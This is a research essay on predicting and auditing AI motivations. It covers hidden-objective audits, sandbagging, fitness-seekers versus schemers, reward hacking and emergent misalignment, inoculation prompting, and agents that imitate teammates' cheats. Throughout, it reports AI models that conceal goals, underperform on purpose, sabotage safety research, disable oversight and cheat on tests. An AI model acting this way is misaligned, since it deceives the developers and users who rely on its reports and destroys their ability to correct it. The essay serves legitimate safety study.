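In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors could find a model's hidden objective. They trained the model to exploit known flaws in reward models, the programs that score answers during reinforcement learning, and to conceal this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong. VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* reports that three teams had the model's weights and samples of its training data, and all three found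 the objective. The fourth team, which could only query the model, failed. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concludes that success relied heavily on the training data.

That may be true, but four teams are too few to establish it. If access made no difference and one team was bound to fail for other reasons, the team limited to queries would still have a one-in-four chance of being the one that failed. The teams may also have differed in skill. The successful teams had both the weights and the data, so it is unclear which of the two they needed. All four teams also examined a single model with a single secret.

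Later tests have had mixed results. In one by Anthropic, a human auditor correctly distinguished three models trained to sabotage their developers' work from two harmless ones, but an automated auditor working alone identified only one of the three sabotaging models. Those models did not try to hide. *Auditing games for sandbagging* describes a harder case, in which some models deliberately performed below their ability. The auditors were more than 90% confident that each of three harmless models was doing this. They put the chance at only 25% for one model that was doing it, and judged it the only model fit for release.

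The largest study is *AuditBench* (2026), by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to confess. An automated auditor running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, with up to ten guesses per investigation. With ordinary conversation alone, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of investigations. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by using a second language model to write many different openings for the audited model to continue, without access to its internals. Tools that examined or altered the activations helped less, and one meant to make models more honest lowered the rate to 22.3%.

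These results make it less likely that access to the weights alone explains the success of the three teams in 2025, although human experts may use that access better than an automated auditor. They also show that how a model was trained affects how easily testers can find its hidden behavior. Models that had learned a behavior from documents describing it were easier to expose than models that had learned it from demonstrations. With the best tool, the auditor succeeded in more than 80% of its investigations of the models trained on documents.

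None of the 13 sets of tools included the training data, so the study does not measure how much the data would help an auditor. Sheshadri and colleagues have published the data along with the models, so someone could repeat the 2025 comparison on 56 models instead of one.

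## Predicting an AI's motivations from what its training rewards

In reinforcement learning, a developer has no example answers to read in advance, but knows what is rewarded and can ask which motivations would lead an AI to get high reward. Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the behavioral selection model in December 2025 as a method for answering that question.

One way to predict an AI's motivations is to treat its decisions as the combined effect of many cognitive patterns, which are computations inside the AI that influence its actions. In a cleaning robot, one pattern might make the arm reach out whenever trash is in view. If reaching for trash earns reward, training strengthens the pattern, so it has more influence on what the robot does later. After training, we should therefore expect the patterns that cause rewarded behavior. A motivation is a pattern that favors whichever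 actions the AI expects to bring about a particular result, such as passing a test. The word is shorthand for a regularity in behavior and does not imply that the network contains anything like a human desire.

### The causal graph for a coding agent

Mallen and Shlegeris illustrate the method with a simplified coding agent. Their causal graph shows what the agent's actions lead to:

1. The agent's actions determine how many tests its code passes and what score a reward model gives its work.
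2. The tests passed and the score add up to the reward.
3. The reward determines how much training strengthens the patterns behind the actions, and therefore how much influence they have in deployment, when people put the AI to use.
4. Influence in deployment can lead to other things, such as long-term power.

A forecaster judges a motivation by finding its goal on the graph and asking whether pursuing that goal would also increase the motivation's influence. The answer can depend on what the AI is able to do. Suppose the computer copies each reward into a log file, and an AI wants the number in the log to be high. The motivation gains influence if passing tests is the only way to raise the number. But if the AI can edit the log, it can raise the number without earning any more reward, so the motivation gains no influence.

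Three kinds of motivation do as well as possible on this graph. A *fitness-seeker* wants reward, or influence in deployment for its own sake. A *schemer* wants something that influence would help it get, such as a world full of paperclips decades from now, and earns reward in training so that it will still exist to pursue that goal. A *kludge* is a mixture of narrow motives that together earn high reward, such as passing tests in coding tasks and flattering the user in conversations. Kludges resemble the learned, context-dependent influences on behavior that shard theory describes.

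### A thousand tasks and 20 faulty tests

Doing what the user wants is not on that list because tests are imperfect. Suppose an agent trains on 1,000 programming tasks and gets one point for each task in which its code passes every test. In 980 tasks the tests are sound. In each of the other 20, one test expects a wrong answer, so a correct program fails. To pass, the agent has to recognize that test's input and return the wrong answer. This is reward hacking, which means earning reward through a flaw in the scoring.

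| What the AI wants | Points on 980 sound tasks | Points on 20 faulty tasks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user wants | 980 | 0 | 980 |
| To pass tests | 980 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Reward | 980 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Long-term power | 980 | 20 | 1,000 |

On the 980 sound tasks, all four AIs write the same correct programs. Evidence favors one explanation over another only if it is more probable under that explanation. Each program is equally probable under all four, so the ratio of the probabilities is 1 for each task and 1 for all 980 together. An observer who started out undecided between the first two rows would still be undecided after all 980 tasks. One faulty test would show which of those two is right, but nothing in training distinguishes the last three rows from each other.

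The AI with the lower score can still be the one that training produces. Let p be the chance that the test-passing motive, rather than the wish to do what the user wants, controls the agent on a given task. The average reward per task is then

0.98 + 0.02p

In a simple form of reinforcement learning, the push toward the test-passing motive is proportional to 0.02 × p × (1 − p). This product is 0.005 if p starts at 0.5 and about 0.00002 if p starts at 0.001. The push is about 250 times weaker in the second case because an agent that almost never cheats gives training almost no cheating to strengthen. Mallen and Shlegeris think many current models finish training without ever having tried some of the hacks that would have earned reward.

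A forecaster therefore also needs a prior, which here means everything besides reward that makes a motivation more or less likely. The prior includes what the model learned in pretraining and any tendency of training to favor simple motives or fast computations.

The four motivations lead to different behavior after training. The third column of the table below covers what Mallen calls an honest test, in which developers truthfully offer the AI control over its own reward in an isolated system and watch what it does.

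| What the AI wants | A user's test is faulty | Developers offer it control of its reward | It could secretly disable oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user wants | Reports the test | Declines | Leaves oversight alone |
| To pass tests | Cheats | Has no use for the offer | Leaves oversight alone |
| Reward | Cheats if the work may be graded | Sets its reward to the maximum | Disables it if that raises its current reward |
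| Long-term power | Cheats if that helps it stay in use | Declines, in order to stay in use | May well disable it |

These are pure cases, and real AIs probably have mixed motives. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) adds that the danger from a reward-seeker depends on how long a period its reward covers. An AI rewarded after each short task has no time to seize power to get that reward, but one that treats its whole deployment as a single task might have time.

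The honest test also has limits. The AI may not believe the offer, and if developers train away every failure, the AI may just learn to distrust such offers. Developers might also end up with an AI that wants influence and passes the test to keep it. Discarding AIs that behave badly in tests is also a form of selection, so the graph should include developers' decisions as well as the reward.

In a later clarification, Mallen uses reward hacking to show why the distinction matters. An AI that cheats on a test may do so out of a narrow habit or a general desire for reward. The habit is unlikely to lead to a new strategy for taking control of the reward, but a capable AI with the general desire would have a reason to look for one.

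### Does reward create a desire for reward?

Alex Turner, who co-proposed shard theory, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that an AI trained with reward need not want reward. Reward strengthens the computations that led to it, whether or not they were aimed at getting reward. An agent that earns reward for eating pizza might come to want pizza. Turner would call it a "reward optimizer" only if it reliably chose reward without pizza over pizza without reward. The argument applies to the common training methods that simply make rewarded actions more likely.

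The behavioral selection model is compatible with most of Turner's argument. It assumes only that a desire for reward is one of several motivations that would score well in training, not that reward creates this desire. Turner shows that nobody can infer the desire from the training method alone, but that doesn't rule out the desire forming.

Turner has also dropped one of the original reasons for doubting that reinforcement learning would make an AI optimize for reward. In 2022 he expected an AI to settle on its values before it knew what reward was, but language models read about reward in pretraining. He now thinks reward optimization is more likely, though he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce it spontaneously. He points out that nearly all the reward hacking seen so far consists of unintended solutions to tasks, such as writing the expected answers into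 a program. In an Anthropic experiment that gave a model the chance to rewrite its own reward function, the model did so in only 8 of about 33,000 trials.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found a way to test for the desire more directly. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents about how programs should be written. In one set of documents, the grader rewards list comprehensions (a compact way of writing loops in the Python language) and another authority, such as the user, prefers ordinary loops. In the other set, the preferences are reversed. The researchers then measured

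grader gap = share of comprehensions in the first copy − share in the second

If the copies used comprehensions in 80% and 30% of their programs, the gap would be 50 points. A model that always wrote in its own favorite style would have a gap of zero, and one that sided with the user would have a negative gap.

The team applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during training. The gaps stayed small when the documents described a conflict between two other authorities. In a version of the open model GPT-OSS-120B that Redwood Research had trained to reward hack, the gap for comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 in the original. One late version of o3 was asked for a random odd number, alongside a stray note about a grader that rewarded even numbers. It answered 4, which comes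 close to choosing reward without pizza.

However, the grader gap does not show why a model sides with the grader. A schemer that expects reward to protect its long-term goal would have a large gap too.

In *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, Yudelson and Ivanov (2026) found less sign of a general drive. They trained the open models GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5 on many coding tasks with different flaws. Both models learned to hack and sometimes did so in unfamiliar settings. In those settings, though, they often tried the first trick that came up and then stopped, even when a little searching would have revealed an easy way to get full reward. The researchers concluded that the models had learned a toolkit of tricks, which is closer to a kludge. This result is compatible with the 86-point gap if these models seek reward mainly in tasks like those they trained on, since that gap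 also came from programming. Mallen wrote more recently, in Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, that misalignment in current AIs is still somewhat incoherent but increasingly resembles fitness-seeking.

### Counting possible goals

If several motivations earn the same reward, some people try to decide which one an AI has by counting the goals that fit each. *Counting arguments in AI safety* describes the general form of this argument, which is that an X is much more likely than a Y when there are many more Xs and no strong reason to expect a Y. Applied to motivations, the argument is that a high-scoring AI is probably a schemer, because almost any long-term goal could give it a reason to scheme, while only a few goals amount to wanting reward or wanting what the user wants.

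Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks cannot learn. Suppose a network has learned to tell cats from dogs and is then given 20 new photographs. There are 2²⁰ (about a million) ways to label them, all consistent with the training photographs, and only one is correct. If every labeling were equally likely, the network would get about half the photographs wrong. Real networks do far better because training strongly favors some labelings over others.

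Defenders of the worry about scheming have conceded that simple counting describes training poorly, because it assumes that all goals are equally likely. But one critic of Belrose and Pope answered that networks generalize well partly because researchers spent years finding techniques that prevent overfitting, and that nobody yet has equivalent techniques for preventing scheming.

Both sides would need to know how strongly training favors each kind of goal, and nobody has measured this. In the behavioral selection model, counting is only one part of the prior, and other parts support the opposite conclusion. A schemer has to work out that reward serves its distant goal, while a reward-seeker can skip that step, so any pressure toward faster computation favors the reward-seeker. The model lists candidate motivations and gives some reasons for and against each, but it doesn't assign them probabilities.

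### The same hack under two instructions

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported an experiment that shows how much a forecast based only on reward can miss. They trained models by reinforcement learning on coding tasks with exploitable flaws. The models that learned to exploit these flaws also became misaligned more broadly, for instance by sabotaging safety research and cooperating with malicious people. This is a form of emergent misalignment caused by reward instead of example answers.

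The researchers then told the models in the training prompts that reward hacking was acceptable, a technique known as inoculation prompting. The models still learned to hack, but the prompts reduced the broader misalignment by 75 to 90%, according to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026).

The 1,000 tasks help to explain why the statement could matter:

| What the AI wants | Score if the user forbids cheating on tests | Score if the user allows it |
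|---|---|---|
| What the user wants | 980 | 1,000 |
| To pass tests | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Each time training rewards an AI for cheating when the user has forbidden it, the AI becomes more willing to ignore the user. An AI that follows instructions will also cheat if the user allows it, so rewarding cheating in that case creates no pressure to become less obedient.

A forecaster who saw only the programs and their rewards would have made the same prediction for both groups of models, and been badly wrong about at least one. The behavioral selection model can also take the prompts into account, because it is based on how each motivation would lead an AI to act in each situation. It can therefore explain why obedience might survive, but not why models that learned to cheat on tests would also sabotage research. That probably depends on what the models learned to associate with cheating during pretraining,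 as it does for models fine-tuned on insecure code.

Attempts to repeat the result have had mixed success:

- Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced both effects in the open model Llama-3.3-70B. Hacking made it more misaligned, and with inoculation prompts its scores were very similar to those of models that had never learned to hack.
- Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, got consistent hacking from four open models but inconsistent misalignment. The worst model framed a colleague for wrongdoing in 71% of trials of one test, yet misbehaved in only 3% of another. Their results for inoculation prompts were too noisy to say much.
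- Yudelson and Ivanov found almost no broad misalignment. They also tried the opposite of inoculation, telling the models that hacking was unsafe and completely unacceptable. The models soon went back to hacking and were no more misaligned in other ways.

Anthropic's result is therefore good evidence that the framing of a reward can matter a great deal, but the size of the effect varies too much between models for a forecaster to assume it.

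Inoculation may also leave a model with a motive that depends on the prompt. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small models hacked almost every time when the training prompt hinted at a loophole and almost never once the hint was removed. That is a good outcome if the hint never returns, but Dubiński and colleagues found that prompts resembling the inoculation prompt can bring back broad misalignment, sometimes even when they mean the opposite. They trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions, using a prompt that asked for false answers. When later given the same prompt, it gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 12% of the time if it had trained on its own answers and 22% of the time if it had trained on another model's.

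MacDiarmid and colleagues saw a similar split after they gave their hacking models ordinary safety training on conversations. Misalignment disappeared in tests that looked like conversations, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests of longer, more independent work, as we would expect if the models had a mixture of narrow motives.

### Shaping character through text

Developers use more than reward to shape a model's motivations. Anthropic trains its models on documents about the character it wants them to have, and OpenAI teaches its models written rules. When Mallen and Shlegeris published their causal model, one reader objected that it has no natural way to represent such methods, which may be the most promising ones. Mallen replied that a causal graph can represent any process that strengthens some patterns over others, including the choice of texts. Even if it can, a forecaster would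 still have to know what an AI learns from a given text.

Jose and Stastny's experiment shows why this is difficult. They trained Llama on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws, instead of putting the reassuring statement in the prompt. The model seemed convinced. It spoke well of hacking, even when challenged, and approved of its own hacks. But after they taught it to hack through reinforcement learning, it became more misaligned than models that had not seen the documents. Its combined scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other models.

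Documents could still influence what the model learned from reward. In another version, the documents described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences. After learning to hack, the model justified its ethical choices by their consequences much more often, although neither the documents nor the hacking had much effect alone. Jose and Stastny suggest that text can create a new association more easily than it can remove one established in pretraining. They used one model and far less text than a large developer might, so character training at full scale could work better. But in their experiment, predicting the model's behavior from its stated opinion of hacking would have given the wrong answer.

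### Reflection and the influence of other AIs

Mallen considers reflection the most important thing the model leaves out. An AI that notices a conflict between its motives might think about it and adopt a goal that training never rewarded. Mallen thinks this could even be the main source of AI motivations. The model also leaves out culture. Much of what people want comes from other people, and AIs that share memories and messages could influence each other in the same way. Mallen expects this to matter more once AIs can work coherently for longer, and considers the model most useful in the short to medium term.

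AIs already influence one another within a single task. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test. The instructions forbade them to cheat and told them to report any task they could not complete as specified. Some agents worked alone, and others could open a record of their teammates' programs, which usually showed whether the system had accepted each one. These are the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, from several experiments:

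| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only the task | 7% |
| Teammates' honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

A tester who had watched only agents working alone would have predicted that 7% would cheat, but 94% of agents that saw an accepted cheat went on to cheat. More tests of agents working alone would not have improved the prediction, because none would have included a teammate's work. The agents' weights were the same throughout, so the difference came entirely from what they saw. The 94% comes from teams in which the cheats arose naturally. Vaid got similar figures after planting the cheat, which rules out the possibility that the rate was high only because those teams had problems where cheating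 was easy.

A tester who knew that training rewards passing tests could have predicted that agents might cheat, but not that so few would cheat alone and so many in a team. Vaid considers two explanations, which may both be true. Agents may take the acceptance of a cheat as permission, which fits the drop in cheating from 96% to 68% when a note reversed that acceptance. Agents may also learn from the cheat how to pass a test that every correct program fails, which fits the fact that some copied rejected cheats.

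Forecasts based on one company's models can also fail for another's. Every OpenAI model that Vaid tested became more likely to cheat after a cheat was accepted, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. The experiment cannot show what in Claude's training made the difference.

It is also unclear how long the influence lasts. When agents moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, with an empty record, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each could see six neighbors' unlabeled work. On the first problem, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so a tester extrapolating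 from the first problem would this time have predicted far too much cheating.
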